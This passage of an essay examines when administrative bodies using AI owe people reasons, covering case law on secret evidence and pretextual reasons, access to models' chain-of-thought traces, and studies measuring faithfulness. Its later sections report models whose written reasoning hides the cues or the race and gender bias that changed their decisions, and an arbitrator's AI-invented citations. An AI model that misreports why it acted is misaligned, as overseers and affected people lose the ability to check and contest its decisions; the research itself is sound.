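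The same kind of minimum applies to some decisions that do not involve detention. Britain refused to admit ZZ, a French citizen, on grounds of public security. According to FRA's *CJEU* (2013), a case summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency, the Court of Justice ruled that the authorities may withhold only what is strictly necessary and must tell the person the essence of the grounds "in any event". When the case returned to England, the Court of Appeal distinguished the grounds from the evidence for them. According to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014), the need to keep evidence confidential could affect how the authorities conveyed the essence of the grounds, but could not justify withholding that essence. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* adds that the national court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence.

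Knowing the reasons for a decision is of limited use unless a court can also check the evidence for them. The EU froze Yassin Kadi's funds after a United Nations committee listed him as a suspected supporter of terrorism. He received a summary of the reasons and denied every one, but he needed a court to demand proof. In 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the freeze, and European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains that none of the reasons linking him to terrorism had been substantiated.

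The disability claimant is in a similar position, although no one is protecting an informant. If the letter told him about the gap in his hospital appointments, he could reply that a private clinic had treated him during those two years and that the agency never requested its records. An auditor with full access to the model could not know that. But the claimant could not tell whether the model treated everyone with such a gap the same way.

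### The individual and the public

These rulings protect the affected person first, and the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a moral argument for doing so. In an interview with Stanford HAI, *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), she cites Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose main character is arrested and executed without ever learning the charge. She says part of the horror is that he cannot make the process fair, because he cannot disprove a charge he does not know.

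Vredenburgh calls explanation a right because a right gives an individual grounds to object even when a system works better overall. The right can still be overridden if honoring it is burdensome enough, and it may require less in some areas than in others. She suggests that an employer might owe a rejected applicant only a broad outline of the reasons, whereas the criminal law needs clear rules because an arrest can do so much damage. Since few people have time to study the systems used to judge them, she also proposes expert representatives, legally bound to act in their clients' interests, who could find out what happened and explain it.

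In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, the legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi start from respect for people's agency, their capacity to understand and weigh reasons for themselves. Building on Mashaw's view that unexplained power treats a citizen as an object, they ask whether information about a system's design could be enough. They imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit and explains only who appointed her, under which laws, and how carefully she avoids bias. This may be true and useful, but the applicant still does not know why she refused him. Sarid and Ben-Zvi think an agency does much the same if it describes a model's training data and method but cannot explain the model's prediction about a particular person.

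They conclude that using a model nobody can explain has a moral drawback, which greater speed or accuracy may sometimes outweigh. They also worry that if agencies base more and more decisions on predictions no one understands, public life as a whole will become harder to understand, including for people who have never received an unfavourable decision.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that those who use AI to govern owe explanations primarily to the political community, but also to the people affected. Governing here means setting and enforcing an institution's rules, so both states and large technology platforms can govern. This power threatens people's freedom, equality and control over their shared life. To be legitimate, it must follow proper procedures and have democratic authorisation, and citizens must be able to find out whether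 it meets these conditions.

Lazar illustrates the last step with a town that decides to appoint 100 special litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. The residents agreed to have constables, but the passer-by cannot establish that this person is one. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority, which in his view cannot be granted secretly because it partly consists in people being able to recognise it.

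A duty to the community requires officials to be able to explain a decision if asked, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow. They need not explain every decision. Lazar wants them to disclose the rules a system applies, the data behind it, how easily small changes would alter its results, and which people are responsible for it. Officials can disclose much of this without a technical account of the model. Whether they should explain single decisions or the whole system depends partly on the stakes. Lazar thinks explaining the system is more urgent when each decision matters little but the total effect is large, as when a platform promotes or hides posts.

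Suppose the city's parking permit system wrongly rejects every bill from one electricity supplier and turns away 3,000 residents a year. Each of them loses an afternoon and gets a letter correctly saying that the system did not accept their proof of address. Only someone who looked at the refusals together would see the fault. Something similar, but far more damaging, happened in Australia's Robodebt scandal, in which an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. Lazar recounts that a class action revealed the system had averaged people's incomes, which it should not have done.

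When secrecy is needed, Lazar thinks a military force should explain its AI-assisted decisions in a secure setting to the elected representatives who oversee it, but not to the enemy. This would not be enough for AF, because a parliamentary committee could learn everything about control orders without discovering that he had an innocent explanation. But Lazar also makes the chance to see the evidence and mount a defence a condition of legitimate power, so his theory leaves room for giving AF the gist of the case against him.

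The individual and public arguments also apply to different people. The visa applicants whom the Home Office's tool rated for risk did not belong to the community that authorised the Home Office, so their claim to an explanation must rest on how the decision affected them. The public has an interest in knowing about the tool even if every applicant was content with the result.

### The objection from medicine

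The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure defends a version of the rule that public bodies should never use an unexplainable model for an important decision. He appeals to public reason, the idea, associated with John Rawls, that people who exercise political power must justify it on grounds that others can reasonably accept. The rule would appear to cover medical AI, since health is a vital interest, but the legal scholar Da Silva (2023) argues in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that it should not.

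Da Silva agrees that people deserve reasons, but thinks public reason calls for reasons why a tool is permitted, which a regulator can give without knowing how the tool works. Clinical trials, safety reviews, professional guidelines and informed consent rules help show whether using the tool is justified. Doctors prescribed lithium for years without knowing exactly how it helped. Demanding more from software could deprive patients of the most accurate tools. It might not make patients safer either, since some studies have found that people given explanations of a model became worse at noticing its mistakes.

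Da Silva tests this with an imaginary tool that performs well across varied populations, keeps doing so on new data, and leads to better long-term health than the average practitioner achieved without it. An audit then suggests that its recommendations rest on some very odd inputs. He would investigate further but leave the tool in use. It is hard to disagree, because withdrawing it would harm patients for the sake of an explanation that many of them might not want.

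Lazar considers a similar objection and replies that medicine has features that other uses of AI often lack. Trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same outcome. But when a judge keeps a defendant in custody because a model predicts another arrest, no one can find out whether that defendant would have been arrested if released.

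A disability review is closer to the custody decision than to the treatment. The agency may want to save money, while the claimant wants to keep his benefit. Whether he is entitled to it is partly a legal judgement, so no later recovery or relapse will show who was right. Successful appeals are some evidence of error, but as Eldridge's case showed, the success rate depends heavily on which cases one counts. The claimant also cannot refuse to have his benefit ended, as a patient can refuse a recommended treatment.

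Suppose, though, that the agency could show that its model was right 95% of the time. Sarid and Ben-Zvi would call this a second-order reason, because it supports relying on the prediction without revealing what the prediction is based on. They accept that an agency may have to act on such reasons when it has no more facts to go on and must still choose. The claimant's case is different, because something in his file determined the recommendation and he does not know what it was. The House of Lords faced a related problem when it held that strong secret evidence could not make up for telling a suspect too little. That ruling was about government secrecy and does not govern AI systems, but the claimant, like AF, cannot correct a mistake that no one has described to him.

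Da Silva's objection therefore defeats the claim that high-stakes decisions are always illegitimate without an explanation. Trials can justify using a cancer-screening model even when the stakes are enormous. The objection is much weaker when an authority uses a model against someone who has not consented and who may know facts missing from the file. Da Silva doesn't claim to settle such cases, since he sets out to defend "at least lower risk" tools in healthcare.

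### Who gets to read a model's reasoning

A welfare agency that buys a language model can pass on only as much of the model's reasoning as the developer lets it see. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and showed users a summary of the chain of thought instead of the raw text. Businesses that connected their software to o1 through its API paid for the hidden text without receiving it. Anthropic initially showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but in May 2025 it began summarising the longer chains of thought of its newer models and invited customers who needed the originals to contact its sales team. Google introduced summaries for its Gemini models the same month. The Chinese developer DeepSeek showed the full chain of thought of its R1 model and published the model for others to run.

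Developers give several reasons for withholding raw traces. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, regard two as legitimate. Competitors could train their own models on the traces, and a chain of thought sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, also mention operating costs. A model has already written its chain of thought before anyone asks to read it, so most of the added cost would come from storing and screening the text and helping people understand it.

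Chen and colleagues also see advantages in full disclosure. It can build trust and help people diagnose errors, and it lets others train smaller models, which is the copying that developers want to prevent. As a compromise, they propose tiered access, with different arrangements for academic, business and general users, backed by licences and safeguards. The tiers depend on the type of user, so the disability claimant would presumably count as a general user however much he stood to lose, while a company using the same model to write advertisements would get business access.

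Davies and Bearman would give raw traces to qualified third parties, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside the developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has already received raw chains of thought from the developers taking part in its pilot assessment of frontier risks. Google DeepMind has said it may grant such access where this is proportionate to a specific goal. These arrangements are voluntary and serve a different purpose from a statement of reasons, since an evaluator who reads traces to learn whether monitors can catch dangerous behaviour has no duty to find out why one man lost his benefit.

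A representative of the kind Vredenburgh proposes could fill that gap by reading the full trace under a duty of confidentiality and advising the claimant about it. Unlike a special advocate, the representative could usually keep talking to the claimant after reading the trace, because benefit files rarely contain state secrets.

The developers' grounds for withholding traces are also weaker when the request is for a single file than when it is for public access to everything. A competitor would need a great many traces to train a model, and a few pages about someone's back pain are unlikely to explain how to build a weapon. But the claimant might gain little from reading those pages. When OpenAI published the chains of thought of some misbehaving agents, it added "plain-language interpretations". Davies and Bearman suggest this was presumably because readers would have struggled with the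 original. An accurate paragraph could give the claimant a deeper explanation than several pages of raw text.

### Wider or deeper?

When a decision threatens one person's livelihood, the most urgent need is to give that person a more specific explanation. He may be the only one who knows that the facts are wrong, and outside experts cannot supply information he was never asked for. The security cases show the danger of adding outside reviewers instead. A judge and a special advocate both examined AF's file, and he still could not defend himself.

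As the stakes rise, the reasons should also go to people other than the claimant, because he cannot test whether the explanation is accurate or whether the model treats other people differently. An expert or a court can test both, but needs much more detail than he does. That detail may include his medical history, which is a good reason to keep this group small. A regulator or the public needs information about the whole system, and the case for providing it grows with the number of people affected, even if each of them loses only an afternoon at the permit office.

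A developer's refusal to disclose could still defeat all of this, and the law on control orders suggests a remedy. If the court refused to let the Home Secretary keep material secret, the Home Secretary had to disclose it or stop relying on it, and without it an order that depended on it would fall. Baroness Hale remarked in the 2007 case that authorities elsewhere had found, when pressed, that they could disclose more than they first thought. A similar rule for AI would stop a welfare agency from relying on a model's recommendation unless the agency could tell the claimant enough to respond to it. The agency might lose an accurate tool, but it would also have a strong reason to settle access before signing the contract, while the developer still wanted the sale.

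## Must the stated reasons be the real ones?

The disability claimant could get a detailed explanation and still argue about the wrong thing. His letter cites the March medical report, so he might spend months gathering evidence against it, even though the model's recommendation depended on the gap in his hospital appointments. Whether the agency broke the law depends on how truthful official reasons have to be. American courts have addressed that question since the 1940s, and their answers conflict.

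### The grounds the agency gave

In the late 1930s, the managers of a utility holding company wanted the Securities and Exchange Commission to approve their plan to reorganise the company. While the Commission considered their proposals, they bought 12,407 of the company's preferred shares for about $328,000. Under the plan, they would have received new stock with a book value of about $1.16 million. The Commission found no fraud or concealment, but it ordered them to give up the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest, because it believed that courts had long forbidden people in positions of trust to trade in this way.

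The courts had never gone that far, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). By then the Commission's lawyers had a better argument. They said that managers control the timing of a reorganisation, and that the Commission had enough experience of the dangers to justify a strict rule. Justice Frankfurter replied that the Commission might have been able to adopt such a rule but had not relied on one when it made the order. Judges had to assess the order on the grounds the Commission had acted on. Those grounds were mistaken, so the Court sent the case back.

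Courts hold agencies to their stated reasons more strictly than they hold legislatures or other courts. As Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and an appeals court may affirm a judgment that a lower court reached for the wrong reasons. Frankfurter's justification was that Congress had given the choice of policy to the Commission, so judges who supplied their own reason would be making that choice for it.

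Justice Black, dissenting, thought the Court was only making the Commission reword its opinion, and later events suggest he was partly right. The Commission "recast its rationale" and reached the same result, which brought the case back to the Supreme Court in 1947. This time the Court upheld the order.

Under *Chenery*, a court therefore judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, whether or not those reasons actually drove the decision. If the letter to the claimant cited only the March report, the welfare agency's lawyers could not defend the decision in court by citing the gap. But if the report was enough to justify ending the benefit, *Chenery* would not help him discover that the gap had mattered.

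### What officials were thinking

Courts have also been reluctant to question officials about their real reasons for a decision. *United States v. Morgan* (1941) arose from a long dispute over what agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. A lower court had let the agents' lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he reached his decision, including how closely he had studied the record and what he had discussed with his staff. The Supreme Court disapproved, reasoning that a judge cannot be questioned this way about a judgment and that an official with a similar task deserved the same respect.

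*Overton Park*, the 1971 case about a motorway through a Memphis park, allowed courts to question officials about their reasons in exceptional cases. If an official made no findings at the time, a court may call him to testify, because there may be no other way to learn why he acted. If he did make findings, his opponents must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before he can be questioned. An official who writes down a plausible reason is much safer from questioning than one who writes nothing.

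Opponents managed to make that showing after Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census. Government experts predicted that many immigrants would not respond and that the census would miss about 6.5 million people, according to WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt*. Ross said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

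In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court first held that the choice was within Ross's discretion and that he had reasonably explained it. But the government had agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal documents to the record. These showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question and thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office in the Justice Department, without success. The Justice Department's civil rights staff showed interest only after Ross had contacted the Attorney General himself. Their letter drew heavily on material from Ross's department, and they then turned down the Census Bureau's offer to discuss other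 ways of getting the data.

Chief Justice Roberts concluded for the majority that the voting rights explanation "seems to have been contrived". He accepted that officials may come into office with policies they already favour, look for legal support for them and have unstated political motives. But the only reason Ross had given did not explain his decision. Roberts wrote that courts require explanations so that they and the public can examine genuine justifications, and that accepting contrived ones would "defeat the purpose of the enterprise". The question went back to the department, and the government dropped it within weeks.

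Justice Thomas objected that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate explanation. He feared opponents of any policy would now allege pretext and demand documents. Justice Alito thought judges had no authority to ask whether Ross's reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons". Their concern about endless litigation is reasonable, but the majority set a high threshold, and few people who challenge a government decision will see 12,000 pages of its internal papers.

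### Truthful institutions and faithful models

Together, these cases require an agency to give a reason that it adopted when it acted and that played some real part in the decision. The agency need not list every motive or reveal which one mattered most.

A model is faithful when its written reasoning matches its computation. An agency can be truthful even if its model is unfaithful. An official might read the whole disability file, set the model's recommendation aside and honestly conclude that the March report settles the matter. Her letter about the report would be truthful, whatever had led the model to its recommendation. An agency can also be untruthful when its model is faithful. The model might write an accurate trace about the gap, and an official might sign a standard letter about the March report without reading the trace or the report.

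An agency that adopts both the model's recommendation and explanation is harder to judge. Nobody has lied, because the official believes the letter. Yet the March report may have had as little to do with the result as voting rights had with the census question. The table compares the engineers' reruns of the claimant's file with a variation in which either fact alone would have been enough for the same result.

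| What the model sees | Claimant's case | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| March report and gap | End benefit | End benefit |
| Gap only | End benefit | End benefit |
| March report only | Continue benefit | End benefit |

In the claimant's case, the letter cites a reason that played no part in the decision. In the variation, the same letter would omit a real reason without inventing one, which American courts generally allow. The claimant would still be badly off, because he could disprove the report and lose anyway. A rule for AI could sensibly go further than the census ruling and require the agency to disclose every fact that was enough on its own to decide the case against him.

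### Judging the reasons as written

Some lawyers think courts need not ask how a model arrived at its answer. In *Vavilov and Generative AI*, the Canadian law professor Robert Diab considers whether a language model's decision could be reasonable under *Vavilov*, the Canadian judgment that ties the depth of reasons to the stakes. Earlier writers had assumed that it could not, because a model could not give reasons and nobody could inspect its workings. Diab points to experiments in which models given the parties' arguments and the relevant law wrote persuasive reasons with a sound legal basis. Critics can still object that the true basis of such a decision is an opaque technical process, but Diab answers that *Vavilov* is about the cogency of the stated reasons, not how they were produced. A model's decision could therefore be reasonable if its reasons met the standard that courts apply to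 people.

The Federal Court of Canada took a similar approach in *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023). An officer had refused a work permit to Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted to start a business installing lifts and escalators. The officer wrote in the notes that the forecasts were speculative, because Haghshenas expected profits of over $540,000 in the first year but had shown no evidence of any clients. Haghshenas argued that a program called Chinook had generated the decision. The judge found that a visa officer had made it, and added that a decision's validity depends on whether it is reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used".

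This ruling is weak authority for letting models decide. Law360 Canada's *When AI starts making administrative decisions* points out that the government describes Chinook as a Microsoft Excel-based tool with no AI. Nobody had shown, either, that software wrote the officer's reasons. The judge also thought that officials owed Haghshenas few procedural protections. He relied on earlier rulings that foreigners have no unqualified right to enter Canada and that fairness requires less when an applicant can apply again without hardship. Someone losing a benefit he is entitled to has a stronger claim to those protections.

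Later applicants have struggled even to get to an argument about AI, because they need evidence of what the software did but have little right to obtain it. Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI* describes a case showing that speculation about an officer's use of software is not enough to overturn a decision. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes from *Mehrara* (2024), another case about Chinook, that applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the software.

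Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, reaches much the same conclusion as Diab by considering the purpose of explanations. The law requires officials to give a legal basis that people can use to challenge a decision or apply again. It has never required them to describe how their brains produced the decision or which thoughts weighed most. Slosser and his co-authors think software should meet this human standard, "no more, no less", and propose a test. An official and a program each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official picks the more convincing draft without knowing which is which, then finalises and signs it. The finished decision then joins the program's training data.

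This procedure could work well if the senior official decides the case herself, because the reasons she signs would be the agency's own. If she only compares the drafts, it would do little for the disability claimant. She might choose a letter about the March report because it is the tidiest justification available, and the program would learn to write more like it. Slosser limits the proposal to routine decisions that depend on written files and past cases, and accepts that harder cases may need more. He also admits that using today's human standard could discourage agencies from giving better explanations than they do now.

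### Explanations that match the process

Ping's *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results* draws the opposite lesson from American law. An agency's model would have to use the evidence accurately and explain its decisions in enough detail for someone else to reproduce them. The explanations would also need "fidelity to the actual reasoning process the model followed". Ping bases this last requirement on *Chenery*, under which agencies generally may not justify decisions after the fact. Their models should therefore ideally be able to describe the steps they actually took.

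That stretches *Chenery*, because Frankfurter objected to reasons that lawyers supplied after the Commission had issued its order. A model that settles on a result and then composes an argument for it may finish both before the agency sends any letter. The agency would then have stated its grounds in time and satisfied *Chenery*. In its 1947 decision, the Court even accepted new reasons for a result that the Commission had already reached.

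The census ruling supports Ping better, because Roberts required a genuine justification and compared the stated reason with how the decision was made. But he was examining what officials did. His reasoning would justify a duty on models only if an agency that adopts a model's conclusion without examining it also adopts whatever produced that conclusion. That seems right, because an agency with no other basis for its decision has only the model's.

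Ping doubts that chains of thought reflect a model's real reasoning faithfully enough. Some studies found models that reasoned soundly at first but switched at the very end, and one found that written steps can hide the usual signs that a model has made something up. People also tend to trust automated systems too readily, so a plausible explanation may stop an official from checking the result.

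### Someone has to do the reasoning

Pasquale argues that even a perfectly faithful model would not be enough in many cases, because a person must work through what the applicant has said and give reasons in response. In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration* (2024), he and Gianclaudio Malgieri see a strong case for excluding chatbots' output from administrative decisions altogether, because the leading systems are opaque and possibly biased.

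Nevada's plan for unemployment claims illustrates Pasquale's concern. If a referee revises the model's draft instead of signing it, the department investigates the discrepancy. Disagreeing therefore takes more work, which gives a referee with five minutes per case an incentive to sign. Pasquale also cites experts who warned that a court cannot substitute its own judgement for the referee's, so a false finding that the referee signed without checking could bind the judge who hears the appeal.

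His legal model is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a planned bridge to Hindmarsh Island. First Nations women objected that the land was sacred but refused to disclose their grounds publicly. A statute required the responsible minister to consider the representations people had made, but he relied on a summary of important ones. The court held this was not enough. Justice Burchett wrote that the minister had "to apply his own mind" to the issues, though staff could help him find out what the documents contained. Justice Kiefel added that someone who reads only a summary is considering another person's view of the representations.

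Applied strictly, this would rule out Nevada's procedure if referees read only the draft. But Pasquale doesn't expect ministers to read everything. In another Australian case, the submissions ran to more than 700 pages, and he thinks it would be enough for the minister to consider the core arguments and the points that might decide the case. He acknowledges that American law puts more emphasis on explaining a decision than on considering the arguments, so *Tickner* may not apply well in the United States.

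A Canadian court has since annulled a private arbitrator's ruling because he let AI do his reasoning. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a care provider sought about $1.2 million in back payments from a health authority, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. The Quebec Superior Court found that every article and precedent he had based his reasoning on was fictitious, and inferred that he had delegated his authority to AI and failed to check the result. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes it as the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning.

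The arbitrator's conclusion may well have been defensible. The court noted that judges had upheld a similar deadline before, and it had no power to annul an award merely for being wrong or unreasonable. It annulled this one because the parties had chosen a particular person to decide their dispute. It added that writing reasons can change a decision-maker's mind. The court distinguished *Haghshenas* because an officer had made the decision in that case. It left open whether an administrative decision with the same fault could survive if a court found it reasonable, so Diab may still be right about public agencies.

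The parties might never have learned how this arbitrator worked if the software had cited real cases instead of inventing them. Pasquale concedes that it is very hard to tell afterwards whether an official considered the losing side's arguments. He mentions random "thoughtfulness audits", which the law professor Adam Samaha has discussed with some scepticism because they cost money and rubber-stamping is hard to define.

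### A double standard?

People are also unreliable at reporting their own reasoning. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Of the shoppers, 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by naming a plausible cause, without having observed the real one.

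If officials' stated reasons are not always their real ones, it may be unfair to demand more from software. Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard while overlooking how opaque human decisions are. They would explain an algorithm's decision roughly as we explain a person's, by the considerations that counted for and against it, without requiring an account of its inner mechanics. *AI on the path to good decisions* (2026) goes further and attributes most objections to AI decisions to assumptions that favour humans, not to evidence about which decisions are better.

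Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) argue in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that some situations call for a double standard that demands more transparency from algorithms than from people. They apply this argument to automated transport.

The objection succeeds against a demand for the complete causal history of every decision, which no official could provide and no claimant could use. It is less persuasive against a demand to check whether the cited reason made a difference. Courts avoid examining how officials actually reasoned partly because questioning a cabinet secretary is intrusive, and because nobody can make her decide the same case again with no memory of her first decision. Engineers can run a file through a model twenty times with one fact changed, without intruding on anyone. If Nisbett and Wilson could have run this test on officials, the law might well have required it long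 ago.

The comparison also overlooks the colleagues around a human decision-maker. If an official misjudges her own motives, her colleagues may notice, and they won't necessarily make the same mistake. A single model may handle every file, so whatever it fails to report about one claimant it may fail to report about thousands. These differences justify testing models more than officials, but they don't show that officials' stated reasons are good enough. An agency that tested its model might also want to check whether its staff had been giving reasons that weren't the real ones.

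### Stakes or suspicion

American courts look behind stated reasons when they have grounds for suspicion, whatever the stakes. The census affected the whole country, but the judges examined Ross's motives because the documents contradicted him. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect courts to treat AI the same way. If a regulation is well supported and well explained, judges are unlikely to ask how the agency used AI unless something outside the explanation makes them suspect that it relied on AI too much. But if a judge already distrusts the agency's reasons, learning that a model helped write them may tip the judge against the agency.

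Orbea and Froude, in *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, would give the stakes a larger role. They want courts to look harder at an agency's use of AI when the policy affects people's rights or safety, when Congress has left the agency broad discretion, and when the AI did substantive work such as drafting a rule. One of their examples is a policy on where to house pregnant immigrant teenagers who arrive without their families. Officials would have to choose between stricter and freer care and decide what medical choices to offer. Orbea and Froude think a model has no experience or convictions on which to base such judgements.

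It is reasonable to require suspicion before investigating officials' reasons, because people who hide a motive often leave evidence of it, as Ross's staff did in emails and telephone calls. A model can give the wrong reason without hiding anything, and its letter will look like all the others. The disability claimant would need the engineers' results to raise a suspicion, but under a rule like the one in *Overton Park* he would need a suspicion before he could get them. Agencies therefore have to test their models' reasons routinely, before anyone complains.

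Testing whether a stated reason is the real one costs money and prevents more harm where a false reason does more damage, so the amount of testing should depend on the stakes. A city could check a sample of its parking permit refusals each month. A welfare agency could rerun every file in which the model recommends ending a benefit, leaving out the fact given as the reason in the letter to the claimant. If the recommendation stayed the same, an official would have to find out what else had been enough to produce it and tell the claimant, or decide the case herself.

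The rule against invented reasons should apply regardless of the stakes. Once the city knows the real reason for a decision, stating it takes no more work than stating a false one. If the permit system rejected the resident because it misread her street name, but the city writes to her that her bill is out of date, she will bring a newer one and the system will reject that too.

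## How far does a model's written reasoning show why it acted?

The welfare agency would need fewer reruns if it could rely on its model's chain of thought. If the trace for the disability claimant had mentioned the gap in his hospital appointments, an official could have included it in the letter. Researchers have spent several years testing how often traces mention the facts that changed a model's answer. Their results range from almost always to never, depending on the model, the kind of fact and the counting method.

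### Planting a cue

The most common test resembles the engineers' experiment with the man's file. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say B. Then they ask again with a cue added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the cue probably made the difference, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor. The result is a simple fraction:

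faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace mentions the cue ÷ all switched answers

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) credits the method to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Turpin and colleagues slanted their prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models followed the slant but gave other reasons for their answers. They tested ordinary language models prompted to write out their steps, and reasoning models might have explained their answers more faithfully.

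Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of cue to questions from two standard exams, one on general academic knowledge and one on graduate-level science. When a cue changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1. Reasoning that omitted the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

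These rates are low, but older models did worse. Chua and Evans, in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), found that R1 mentioned one kind of cue in 59% of the cases where it switched its answer, compared with 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model. Neither model mentioned a second kind of cue at all.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and more than 41,000 runs. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for a version of DeepSeek's V3.2. Model size was a weak predictor of the rate, which varied greatly with the type of cue.

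| Cue added to the question | Switched answers | Share whose trace mentions the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

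Cues that suggested cheating appeared in the models' written reasoning more often than social pressure did. Under a law that relied on this reasoning, it might therefore be easier to catch a model using a stolen answer key than a model deferring to what the previous assessor wrote in the file. Deference is likely to be the more common problem in a welfare office.

The rates also depend on the researchers' choices. R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that his cues were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his grader accepted a broader range of mentions. On the same traces, his two grading methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. A regulator that required a faithfulness rate of 75% would also have to specify the cues and the grader, or developers could pass by choosing easy cues and a lenient grader.

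For people affected by a decision, the most worrying result is that final answers often leave out a cue that the trace mentions. Young's keyword searches found the cue in about 87.5% of the traces but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young reads the difference as suppression, though an answer to a multiple-choice question may leave out the professor merely because it is short. Either way, someone who receives only the final explanation could miss an influence that the trace records. This strengthens the case for letting a claimant's representative see the trace.

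### Changing the trace

Unlike cue tests, which change a model's input, a second group of tests changes only its written reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and reworded them, then checked whether the answers changed. Young reports that how much the answers depended on the written steps varied substantially from task to task.

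Suppose the trace in the disability case includes the claim that the man can sit for six hours. The engineers change six hours to one and let the model continue from there. If the model still recommends ending the benefit, the claim probably didn't affect the result. If they delete the whole trace and get the same recommendation, the model didn't need to write anything to reach it.

A trace can pass this kind of test and still mislead the claimant. The model might use every step it writes about the March report but also be influenced by the gap, which it never mentions. An evaluator can check for that unwritten influence by changing the file, since changing the trace shows only whether the written steps mattered. Davies and Bearman conclude that no single test detects every kind of unfaithfulness, and recommend that developers publish results from a set of tests, run both before and after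 the later stages of training. They found no leading developer that reports a comprehensive set.

### Decisions about people

Exam questions with planted answers are a poor guide to administrative decisions, because the planted cue gives the model an answer, whereas real files contain hundreds of facts that might each shift a decision slightly. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models on a more realistic task, deciding which job applicants to interview.

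Karvonen and Marks took real CVs from people in information technology and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or a White applicant, or a man or a woman. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate, in one of four wordings. With little other context, the models treated the groups almost equally. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

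Interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. Every model that showed a bias favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. In one test, having a model reason before it answered removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the employer was highly selective.

Karvonen and Marks then searched the models' reasoning for mentions of race or gender as a factor, using keywords and a second model as a reader, and found none. They examined Claude 4 Sonnet most closely, because its developer had trained it to reason and earlier work suggested that such models might be more open about their reasons. It had selected Black and female applicants for interview 10 to 11% more often. Its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender on 63 CVs, but its reasoning did not acknowledge this in any of those cases. Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, since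 a model can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, but chance would not consistently favour the same groups.

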